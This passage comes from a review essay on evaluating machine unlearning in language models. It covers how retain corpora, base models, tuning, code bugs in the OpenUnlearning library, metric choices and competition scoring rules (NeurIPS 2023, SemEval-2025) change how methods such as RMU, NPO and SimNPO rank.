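The clearer one is in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), which introduces Adaptive RMU, a version of RMU that replaces the fixed distance c with a multiple of the size of each text's original activations. The paper reports two runs on Zephyr-7B with identical settings except for the retain text, which was WikiText in the first and WMDP's own retain corpora in the second. The scores below are for unlearning at layer 7.

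| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| Adaptive RMU with WikiText | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| Adaptive RMU with WMDP's retain corpora | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |

The method removes nearly everything the biology test can measure when the retain corpus is WikiText, but almost nothing with the other retain corpora. Changing the layer doesn't help. At layers 6 and 10, biology accuracy fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%, so the model had lost its general knowledge too.

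The paper attributes the failure to overlap between the forget and retain corpora, which come from the same sources. On average, 20.8% of the single words and 5.5% of the word pairs in the biology retain corpus also occur in the forget corpus. For cybersecurity, the figures are 27.5% and 12.3%. When similar passages appear in both corpora, the forget and retain terms push the same activations in opposite directions. Li and colleagues had chosen WikiText for a similar reason.

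The experiment kept the weight on the retain term at 1,200, which weakens it as a test of the corpora, because a lower weight might have let the method forget more with the new corpora. The result still shows the danger of comparing published scores. In the paper's main results, Adaptive RMU has the lowest biology score of five methods. If the paper had used WMDP's retain corpora and left the other four scores as they were, Adaptive RMU would have had the highest score, above LLMU's 59.5%.

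*CLUE* (2025) varied the retain corpus in a cybersecurity experiment, using either MMLU, which it calls the default retain set for WMDP, or one to ten task-specific datasets. Forgetting was stronger with one task dataset than with MMLU, but weakened as more were added. With seven, the model's MMLU score rose above the score it had reached when MMLU itself was the retain corpus. The paper ran a rival method, WAGLE, only with MMLU. In that comparison, *CLUE*'s method produced more forgetting and kept nearly the same general ability, but it is unknown whether it would also outperform WAGLE with the task datasets.

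The original experiment used MMLU only as the retain test, so using it as the retain corpus too means training the model on the material it is tested on.

There is direct evidence that changing the retain test can change how methods rank. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that forget WMDP about equally well, using ordinary MMLU questions and three altered versions. One version inserts hazardous content into the question, another puts a WMDP question before it, and the third, called Bio-MNCP, puts a short cue about a hazardous topic before it. The correct answer stays the same and is always harmless. In the table, RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training, which makes the forgetting harder to undo.

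| | Ordinary MMLU | Hazardous content inserted | WMDP question in front | Hazardous cue in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

RMU-LAT comes first on ordinary MMLU and last on all three altered versions. The inventors of RA² designed this comparison to show a strength of their own method, so RA²'s first place deserves some caution. The reversal between RMU and RMU-LAT is more convincing because neither method is theirs.

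In one of their examples, the model that RMU produced correctly names chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green. When the same question follows a preface that mentions biosecurity, it answers "This is a saaaa". This failure would matter a great deal to a developer whose users are mostly biologists, but it doesn't show up in the ordinary MMLU score.

### The base model

In the results for different forget corpora, the better method also changes with the model. With the released WMDP corpora, RR beats RMU on biology on Mistral-7B but loses to it on Llama-3-8B. On cybersecurity, RR loses on Mistral-7B and wins on Llama-3-8B. Four teams that each tested a different combination of model and subject would split evenly on which method is better, even if they all used the same corpora, code and scoring.

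A much larger comparison of models uses privacy data. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. They fine-tuned three models on these facts and then tried to remove 1,000 of the people with each of twenty published methods. They ran every resulting model as an agent, a program that reasons in steps and can call tools such as a search engine, and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's output. Their score multiplies three parts:

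K = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change on the other people) × (1 − added breakdowns)

A breakdown is a run in which the agent never produces a proper final answer. If at least half the runs on either group of people break down, the result counts as "collapse" and gets no score. The table shows the best method on each model and three others, with the unmodified model for comparison.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
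|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | **0.763** | collapse | collapse |
| RMU | collapse | **0.726** | 0.530 |
| LoKU | collapse | collapse | **0.743** |
| WGA | collapse | 0.722 | 0.513 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SKU | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.519 |

A different method does best on each of the three models, and two of these three methods collapse on both of the other models. Only ELM and SKU get a score on all three, and both do worse than the unmodified model on Mistral-7B. So none of the twenty methods improves on the unmodified model in all three cases.

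The Llama-3.1-8B results are the weakest part of this evidence because the unmodified agent already broke down on 50.5% of queries, just above the limit for collapse. Yu and colleagues exempt the unmodified agent from that limit, but they count sixteen of the twenty methods as collapsed on this model, including LLMU, which raised the breakdown rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The leaderboard also comes from a single random seed with 200 queries per group, so RMU's lead of 0.004 over WGA on Mistral-7B is not evidence that RMU is better.

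In a smaller experiment that deals with chance better, Yu and colleagues ran six methods on the three models with three random seeds each, 54 runs in all, and split the variation in the score by its source. The method accounted for 64%, the model for 9%, and the interaction between them for 24%. The interaction means that a method did better or worse on a particular model than its own average and the model's average would predict. The best-scoring method again differed by model. It was a corrected version of UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU on Mistral-7B and WGA on Qwen3.5-9B.

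The rankings were still fairly similar from one model to another, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). Testing on one model is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad methods but a poor way to choose between the best two or three, which is what most papers that propose a new method claim to do.

These exact rankings may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Yu and colleagues had to teach the models the facts shortly before removing them, whereas a model learns biology throughout its original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that take images as well as text, using matched sets of real and invented faces and landmarks. With the same settings, NPO destroyed most of the recently taught knowledge in the first pass through the data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more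 slowly. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the difference. Recently taught facts can in principle be removed without damaging anything else, since the model from before they were taught still exists, but under the paper's assumptions removing older knowledge always damages something else.

Models can also respond differently to the same forget corpus because they know different parts of it. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. Kim and colleagues divided fifteen question-answer pairs for each author into three groups of five, and trained the model on the first two groups but not the third. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the first group alone and once on the first and third together. The table gives the model's probability for the correct answers, which starts above 0.99 for everything the model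 had learned.

| Forget corpus | Known facts in the forget corpus | Known facts left out of it | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Known and unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding facts that the model had never learned hardly improved the forgetting, and it badly damaged what the model knew about the authors it should have remembered. Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. A small forgetting step of size η raises the loss on protected text by about η⟨g_forget, g_retain⟩, the step size times the overlap between the gradients for the text to be forgotten and the protected text. A known fact's gradient overlaps little with the protected text's, so a step can target that fact. The overlap is much larger for an unknown fact, because the model holds nothing about it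 that a step could target.

The first row shows the opposite problem. Forgetting five facts about a person did not spread to the other five known facts, which the forget corpus left out. The model's recall of those facts fell no further than its recall of facts about unrelated authors.

Kim and colleagues used only gradient ascent here, so these results show changes in score, not in which method ranks best. TOFU is also a privacy benchmark, but the same mechanism could matter for WMDP. A small model will have learned less than a large one from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget corpus. More of the corpus would then be unknown to the small model, and methods that are sensitive to unknown material would do worse on that model. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how large this effect is.

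As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose building the forget corpus from the model's own answers. They repeatedly prompt the model for facts about a person and keep those that appear consistently. This fits the corpus to the model, but every model gets a different corpus, so researchers comparing models would lose one of the few things they could otherwise hold fixed.

### The tuning

*K-Bench* gave every method the same number of passes through the data. This can be unfair, because a method that collapsed when the training was too strong for it might not have collapsed with gentler settings.

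*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* shows that comparing methods at the same settings can be misleading. It compared RMU with KL minimisation, which makes the forget corpus less likely while keeping the model's predictions on the retain corpus close to the original ones. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. Each method's score was its average accuracy on the retain test minus its average accuracy on the forget test, using examples not seen in training. RMU scored clearly higher at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation scored much higher at 0.00005.

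Either learning rate is defensible, and each comparison used the same one for both methods. Five of the eight earlier image benchmarks the paper reviews use the same settings for every method.

The paper then tuned each of nine methods separately and ranked them again, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. KL minimisation ranked above RMU on LLaVA (third against fifth) but below it on Qwen (seventh against fourth). Proper tuning therefore settles the order of these two methods on each model, but the order differs between models. Across all nine methods, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.75, close to the lowest figure in *K-Bench*.

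The choice of test also changes which of these two methods looks better. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU cut accuracy on classification questions about images of the targeted subjects from 74.9% to 4.5%, but accuracy on the same kind of question without an image fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%. Across all questions, the retain score minus the forget score is 34.0 for KL minimisation and 17.9 for RMU. Counting only the questions with images, it is 15.6 for KL minimisation and 37.2 for RMU.

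The learning-rate result may not apply to WMDP, because the paper attributes part of the sensitivity to images, which make unlearning harder than text alone. On WMDP, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows that the choice of layer changed scores greatly but did not change the methods' average order. RMU with its usual distance, c = 6.5, worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. Activations grow from layer to layer, and in the later layers those for hazardous text were already larger than c. The forget term therefore could not converge, and the activations hardly changed.

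Adaptive RMU avoids this problem by scaling the distance. Its average WMDP accuracy was lower than RMU's by 13.1% on biology and 3.6% on cybersecurity in the early layers, and by 15.6% and 9.6% in the later ones. The choice of layer therefore changed the size of the gap but not which method had the lower accuracy. At layer 7, where the paper makes its main comparison, neither method is better on both benchmarks. Adaptive RMU has the lower WMDP scores (23.7% on biology, compared with 28.8%), and RMU has the higher MMLU score (56.8%, compared with 55.0%). Part of the biology gap also comes from Adaptive RMU scoring below the 25% expected from guessing.

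Even Adaptive RMU can have almost no effect one layer away from a good setting. On Yi-6B, a smaller relative of the Yi-34B that Li and colleagues used, it lowered biology accuracy from 64.8% to 26.1% at layer 7 and 26.2% at layer 9, but only to 63.3% at layer 8. On Mistral-7B, layer 8 gave the lowest biology accuracy of any layer, 24.5%, although MMLU suffered. A researcher who found the best forgetting at layer 8 on Mistral-7B and used the same layer on Yi-6B would conclude that the method doesn't work. Researchers who copy settings from one model to another can easily make a rival method look ineffective by accident.

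### The code

When researchers compare many methods, they usually rewrite some of them to fit a common program, and the rewritten version can differ from the original. To check for this in *K-Bench*, Yu and colleagues ran identical data, including the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, through the original code and their own version, then compared the losses and gradients. They counted any difference above 0.00001 as a disagreement. To test whether the check could detect a real error, they changed one method's loss by 0.1%, and the check caught it on all three models.

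Six of the twenty methods run through OpenUnlearning, a shared library that contains rewritten versions of many unlearning methods. Yu and colleagues compared the code for these six with the formula in each method's paper. The code matched the formula for SimNPO, SatImp, WGA and SOUL, but UNDIAL's loss differed from the published formula by 174% on Llama-3.1-8B, 176% on Mistral-7B and 108% on Qwen3.5-9B.

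They traced the difference to two mistakes in the library. Training code marks positions that it should ignore, such as the user's question, with −100. The library's UNDIAL function used this number to look up a token in the vocabulary. A negative number counts back from the end of the list, so training made one arbitrary token less likely at every marked position. The function then averaged the loss over all positions, including those it should have ignored.

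Yu and colleagues fixed both mistakes, and their version, "UNDIAL-corrected", came first of six on Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone who runs UNDIAL from the uncorrected library trains with a different objective under the same name. But the check compares losses, so it cannot show how many places UNDIAL would drop in a ranking because of the mistakes. Finding out would require running both versions under the same conditions.

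They could not test RMU this way because its loss depends on activations inside the model, not on its output scores. But they did reproduce two earlier RMU results within their tolerance. RMU's scores still vary between teams. On biology with Zephyr-7B, the Adaptive RMU paper reports 28.8% for RMU, 2.4 points below the original result.

Other differences are deliberate. The original code for LLMU and SKU assumes that a model uses separate tokens for the end of a text and for padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Llama-3.1-8B uses one token for both, so Yu and colleagues had to edit the code, and the losses changed by 11% to 19% depending on the model. The edited code is more faithful to the methods, because without the edit it would not have computed the loss that the inventors describe.

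Yu and colleagues also list ten methods that they implemented differently from the released code, in ways that someone repeating the work would notice. Their ELM uses two of the original's three loss terms. Their ME+AP trains a small add-on to the model, whereas the original trains all the weights, and their SPUL lacks the term that protects other knowledge. Most of these changes have a practical reason, such as fitting the work on one processor, but they mean that a low score in *K-Bench* is not a fair measure of the original method. Yu and colleagues say that they neither reproduce nor refute the published results.

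The reverse also happens in *K-Bench*, where one published method, by Cha and colleagues, appears under two names, "LoKU" and "Cha". The two are different configurations run from the same copy of the code. On Llama-3.1-8B, Cha scored 0.344 and LoKU collapsed. The runs also differed slightly in how the invented facts had been added to the model, but in a separate test this explained only 0.1% of the variation in scores.

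Correct code is not enough to reproduce a result either. SimNPO passed the check of its formula, but when Yu and colleagues followed OpenUnlearning's documented recipe for it on TOFU, they measured 0.52 and 0.57 on a test of forgetting, compared with published values of 0.00001 and 0.0003. The model's general ability matched the published figures. The library does not record which settings produced the published values, so Yu and colleagues could not find the cause and do not blame either side.

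## What have shared code and competitions achieved?

OpenUnlearning, the library in which Yu and colleagues found the UNDIAL mistakes, is an attempt to run unlearning experiments on the same code. The organisers of two competitions also standardised the data, the model and the score. A 2026 survey instead recommends that researchers choose their own experiments and report them in full.

### One library for three benchmarks

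Before *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), most methods ran only on the benchmark for which their inventors had written code. RMU existed only for WMDP, UNDIAL had no version for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP, and NPO used different formulas on TOFU and MUSE. *OpenUnlearning* put the three benchmarks behind one interface, so a researcher can write a method once and run it on all three by naming the model, data and settings in a configuration file. An early version of the paper lists 9 methods and 16 metrics, and the library had 13 methods by the time the paper was published at NeurIPS. Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 trained models, so other researchers can try out a new metric without training anything.

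Researchers can now also use metrics from one benchmark on another, such as MUSE's privacy test on TOFU. TOFU tests models on the same questions they trained on, a weakness that Dorna and colleagues addressed by adding paraphrased questions.

Shared code removes accidental differences between implementations, but the user still chooses the model, the corpora, the settings and the stopping point, so two papers that use OpenUnlearning can differ in all of these. A mistake in the library also affects everyone who uses it, as happened with UNDIAL. Shared code is still an improvement on balance, because outsiders can find and fix mistakes that might never be noticed in a private rewrite.

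### A test of the metrics

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether the metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 small models that knew the facts about 10% of TOFU's authors and 30 that did not. Some models in the first group had learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies. Some in the second had trained on wrong answers about the same authors, or on biographies of real celebrities. A metric that only measures the style of the text would therefore fail to separate the two groups.

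Faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it:

Faithfulness = AUC(scores with the knowledge, scores without it)

A perfect metric gets 1, and a metric that cannot tell the groups apart gets 0.5.

The robustness test used about 400 unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues left out models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness, and models that the metric in question did not count as unlearned. They then tried to bring the knowledge back in two ways. Relearning means training the model on the forget corpus again for one pass. Quantisation means storing the model's parameters with fewer digits (here, 4 bits each), which should not teach it anything. The formulas are

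R = min(rise in the reference model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

Q = min(score before quantisation ÷ score after quantisation, 1)

The reference model in R never saw the forget corpus. If an unlearned model regains its score twice as fast as the reference learns it, R is 0.5, which suggests that the metric had missed knowledge that was still there. Q falls below 1 when quantisation raises the score. (The paper's text labels "before" and "after" the other way round, but then Q would reward metrics whose scores jump back up.)

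Robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The table lists six of the twelve metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Q | R | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | Share of the answer that the model can complete without help | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly from those before | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
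| Truth Ratio | Preference for the true answer over a false one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | Whether the model's loss on a text reveals that it trained on it | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength ranks first overall, but even on this metric, unlearned models often regained their scores faster than the reference model learned. Truth Ratio is the best metric for telling the two groups apart but one of the worst under relearning. Dorna and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that no metric is truly faithful or robust.

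The four membership-inference metrics are the least robust of the twelve, yet they make up the entire privacy score in the comparison of methods.

### Eight methods, three rankings

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, scoring each from 0 to 1 for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score combines the four strongest knowledge metrics. The privacy score measures how closely the membership-inference results match those of a retrained reference model, so a model loses points for forgetting too much as well as too little. The utility score combines TOFU's own measure of retained ability with a check for gibberish.

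They report a budget of 27 tuning trials per method. The grids they list have 27 settings for most methods, but 24 for SimNPO and 20 for GradDiff (gradient difference) and IdkNLL. Even so, they tune the methods much more equally than most papers do.

The first four columns below come from their main comparison, which ranks methods by the harmonic mean of all three scores. Their appendix gives the ranking without privacy. The last column is a plain average of the same three scores.

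| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | **0.53** | 0.49 | **0.65** |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
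| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | **0.87** | 0.59 |
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

SimNPO is first in the main ranking and GradDiff is last. When privacy is left out, GradDiff rises to first and SimNPO drops to sixth. With a plain average, SimNPO stays first and GradDiff is second. These rankings use the same models and differ only in how the overall score is calculated.

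In the ranking without privacy, the supposedly ideal reference model would score only 0.47 and rank below six of the eight methods. (The appendix prints 0.58 for it, which is the figure from the three-part score.) A method can beat the reference model by pushing the knowledge metrics lower than they would be for a model that never had the knowledge.

The rule for choosing each method's model causes a separate problem. Dorna and colleagues chose the setting with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because scoring it requires a reference model, which a developer tuning a real model would not have. The main ranking does include privacy, so GradDiff's model won under one score (0.87) and came last under another (0.009). A rule that penalised excessive forgetting would probably have picked a gentler GradDiff setting with a better privacy score. Dorna and colleagues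 warn that the selection rule can change rankings significantly, and they leave open which rule is right.

SimNPO leads RMU by 0.01 in the main ranking, which is too little to mean much when each method is represented by one chosen model. UNDIAL's third place, with a score of 0.42, is also uncertain because the comparison may have used code that Yu and colleagues later corrected. If it did, the score is for a model trained with a different objective.

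### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

Both the metric test and the comparison of methods used TOFU and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters. This choice is practical because an experiment on this model takes about 15 minutes and needs 20 GB of graphics memory, but it also makes the results weak evidence about removing hazardous knowledge.

The results of *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggest that recently taught facts, such as TOFU's, are easier to remove than hazardous knowledge, which comes from a model's original training. TOFU's fictional authors are also largely unrelated, so a method can in principle erase facts about one without affecting the others, whereas hazardous virology shares most of its concepts with ordinary virology.

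The score used for the main ranking is not available for WMDP, because its privacy part needs a retrained reference model. That leaves forgetting and utility, the combination on which GradDiff ranks first. This combination may even be more sensible for hazardous knowledge, since a developer who wants to remove everything a model has learned about enhancing viruses has less reason to worry that the lack of knowledge looks suspicious. SimNPO's first place in the main ranking would then be of no use to that developer.

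The metric test doesn't directly apply to hazardous knowledge either. WMDP measures forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is not one of the twelve metrics. Extraction Strength measures how much of a particular answer a model can recite, but a model that can't recite the answer could still explain a laboratory technique in other words.

The library could support a better comparison than the one its creators ran. It includes WMDP's biology and cybersecurity corpora and can load Zephyr-7B, the model used in many of the WMDP papers discussed earlier. Researchers would need to give each method an equal tuning budget on that model and those corpora, and preferably publish whole tradeoff curves.

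### The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge

In a competition, each team tunes its own method and has a strong incentive to do it well, so nobody can blame a method's poor result on a rival's bad tuning.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large unlearning competition, which ran on the data-science platform Kaggle from September to November 2023. It attracted 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. The model was a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. Teams had to make it forget the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training data.

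Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the trained model. The organisers also kept their evaluation attacks secret so that teams could not tailor methods to them. For the final ranking, they drew a new split between the people to forget and the people to keep. This arrangement could also work for hazard data that nobody can publish.

The scoring rule compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference much more thoroughly than any language-model benchmark does. The organisers ran each method 512 times and also trained 512 reference models without the forgotten photographs. For each forgotten photograph, they then looked at how confident each model was in the correct age group. Simple attacks tried to tell from this number whether a model was unlearned or retrained. Let FPR and FNR be an attack's two error rates, and δ a small constant. The attack's strength is

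ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

With δ near zero, an attack that guesses has error rates of 0.5 and an ε of about 0. An attack that errs 10% of the time in both directions has an ε of about 2.2. The organisers kept the strongest attack for each photograph and gave points for a low ε, halving the points with every step of 0.5. The average over all photographs is the forgetting quality F, and

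Final score = F × (retain accuracy ÷ reference's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ reference's test accuracy)

Methods also had to finish all 512 runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run.

Afterwards, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with methods from the literature. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it, even with the submitted code. Several of the seven beat the older methods. One called "Sebastian", which removed 99% of the model's weights, had the best forgetting quality but lost the most utility.

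This comparison favours the competition entries. Their developers had spent weeks improving this exact score on a public leaderboard, while the older methods were designed for other goals, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested all the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters, with the same settings or light retuning, only some of the winning entries still beat the older methods. Random Label, an older method that assigns random labels to the examples to be forgotten, did better than some of the winners.

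The order of the leading methods was stable when the organisers varied how many models they trained and how often they reused them, except in the variant that needed the least computation. That variant, which the competition itself had used, underestimated one of the leading methods. This stability concerns only sampling error, and the order did change when the data changed.

The scoring rule is out of reach for large language models, which are too expensive to retrain 512 times.

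### SemEval-2025 Task 4

The second competition did use language models. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, and Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report on it. They fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with seven billion and one billion parameters, to memorise 1,387 documents:

- 393 short stories written by another language model
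- 405 biographies of invented people, with fake phone numbers, addresses and social security numbers
- 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia, drawn from OLMo's original training data

About half of each kind were for forgetting and half for keeping. The collection is called LUME, for LLM Unlearning with Multitask Evaluations.

Teams developed their methods on a public part of the data and submitted code, which the organisers ran on a private part. If teams had received the private documents, they could have trained the original OLMo on the retain documents only and scored well without any unlearning. The organisers also set a time limit and accepted up to five programs per team, counting only the best. They received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams.

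The final score is the unweighted average of a task score, a privacy score and accuracy on MMLU. The task score is the harmonic mean of twelve measures of whether a model can complete the documents and answer questions about them, with forget and retain documents measured separately. The privacy score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the success rate of a membership-inference attack, so it is highest when the attack does no better than guessing. For the larger model, the organisers disqualified any entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, which is 75% of the model's original accuracy.

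| Team, larger model | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | **0.706** |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 had the highest final score, but its model did barely better than guessing on MMLU, and only the floor kept it from winning. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% fall in MMLU accuracy. With the harmonic mean that Dorna and colleagues use, AILS-NTUA would have come first even without the floor, scoring 0.65 against 0.52 for SHA256, and ZJUKLAB would have fallen behind both YNU and Mr. Snuffleupagus. If the privacy score had been left out of the average, ZJUKLAB would have won with 0.71 against 0.64 for AILS-NTUA.

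*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by the second-placed team, argues that membership inference and word overlap are not enough to judge unlearning. The team had an obvious interest in making this argument. In OpenUnlearning's tests, membership inference was the least robust kind of metric, which supports part of the argument, but word overlap was moderately faithful and robust.

The floor also affected how teams chose their operating points. Most submissions ended just above or well clear of it, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before crossing it. If so, that was reasonable in a competition, but the MMLU scores partly reflect the rule, and the same methods would have produced different models under a 90% floor. The winner scored 0.443, down from 0.494 before unlearning, and would have narrowly failed that stricter test.

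The competition set no minimum MMLU accuracy for the smaller model, because that model was close to guessing from the start. The five leading teams, including second-placed SHA256, all scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU, so a third of the final score was practically the same for all of them.

The results are better evidence about engineering than about which method is best, because versions of gradient difference were both the winning entry and a failed baseline. AILS-NTUA won by training its version through small add-on modules, with carefully mixed batches of forget and retain text. The organisers' baselines included plain gradient difference, gradient ascent, NPO and a fourth standard method, all run with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues report in *LUME* that none of the four could forget the targeted documents and keep the others.

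Running other people's code also took a lot of work. Many teams had no access to a machine with several processors, and the organisers had to modify almost every submission by hand. A bug made one team's program stop early on the larger model. After the team fixed it, the same method took third place on the smaller model.

### What the protocols fix

The table shows how the OpenUnlearning comparison and the two competitions handled each condition that must match before a reader can attribute a difference in results to the methods.

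| | OpenUnlearning comparison | NeurIPS 2023 | SemEval-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Facts about invented authors | Photographs of certain people | Stories and biographies |
| Forget and retain data | Fixed and public | Fixed and hidden | Fixed, partly hidden |
| Tests | Fixed | Fixed, attacks hidden | Fixed |
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | ResNet-18 | OLMo, 1B and 7B |
| Unlearning code | One library | Each team's own | Each team's own, adapted by the organisers |
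| Tuning | 20 to 27 settings per method | Free | Free |
| Stopping and selection | Best mix of forgetting and utility | Free within a time limit | Free within a time limit and an MMLU floor |
| Final score | Harmonic mean | Product | Plain average |

Results can be compared within each of the three, but final scores cannot be compared between them, and none of them covers hazardous knowledge. The competitions also fix the corpora completely, which removes the largest source of disagreement between WMDP papers but does not help decide which corpora are right.

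### Reporting rules

Reporting rules cost much less than a competition and apply to any experiment. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and propose a set of them. They describe each study in five layers: what someone asked to remove, which parts of a system are in scope, where the information sits, what the method changes, and what conclusion the tests support. They then ask authors to

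- specify the request, the system's boundary, the versions used, the access that the method and the testers need, the intervention and the references for comparison
- show that the model knew the target before unlearning
- declare thresholds, budgets and observation times before testing
- record how the model generated its answers, which attacks they ran, and how uncertain the results are
- report computing, storage and auditing costs separately from the test results

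Papers that use WMDP can easily provide valuable evidence of what a model knew before unlearning. Kim and colleagues found that unlearning facts a model never knew contributes little to forgetting and damages knowledge the model should keep. The model's WMDP score before unlearning provides some of this evidence, but it does not show which parts of the forget corpus the model knows.

Xu and colleagues also specify that an empirical claim of removal passes if the target's remaining influence is at most ε in every declared test, retained utility is at least η, and unrelated behaviour changes by at most κ. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, which closes a common loophole. But authors set the three limits themselves, so two papers could both report a pass when one allowed a 2% loss of utility and the other 20%, though readers would at least see that their limits differed.

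The rules do not list the forget corpus and the retain corpus as separate items, so an author must infer that they belong under "intervention" or "versions". This omission matters because changing the retain corpus was enough to undo almost all of Adaptive RMU's forgetting on biology. In their discussion of OpenUnlearning, Xu and colleagues do say that a comparison must state the capabilities it protects, the privacy criterion, the formula for combining scores and the tuning budget. A checklist for WMDP would need all of these, plus the exact documents in both corpora and the rule for choosing the reported model.

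### Uptake in 2026

Researchers have taken up OpenUnlearning as a code base. The release notes in locuslab's *open unlearning* (2025) say it replaces TOFU's original code, which nobody maintains any more. In their slides, Dorna and colleagues count more than five outside contributions and over 100 forks (copies other programmers have made to work on). Yu and colleagues used it for part of *K-Bench* in 2026.

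There is much less sign that researchers have adopted a common protocol. Yu and colleagues used the library's code with their own models, score and invented people. Users add their own results to the library's leaderboard, so the entries may not have had equal tuning or the same selection rule. The 2026 WMDP papers discussed earlier still differ in their forget corpora, retain corpora or tests. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering work up to mid-2026, still lists standardised evaluation among the things the field lacks.

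## Can different tradeoffs be put on one scale?

Two methods can be hard to rank even when they run on the same code, data and model, because each produces two scores, and often one method forgets more while the other retains more. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from TOFU, where Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the invented authors. Both scores used extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete without help. The original model scored 0.77 on the targeted authors and 0.83 on the others. NPO lowered these scores to 0.09 and 0.50, while gradient ascent lowered both to zero, so gradient ascent forgot more but NPO retained more.

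Each of the two models shows its method at only one training setting, so measuring them more carefully wouldn't settle how the methods compare. With gentler training, gradient ascent might have come close to NPO's result, or it might have no good setting at all. We can't tell which from a single setting. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, changing the learning rate was enough to reverse the ranking of two methods.

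### A floor for retention

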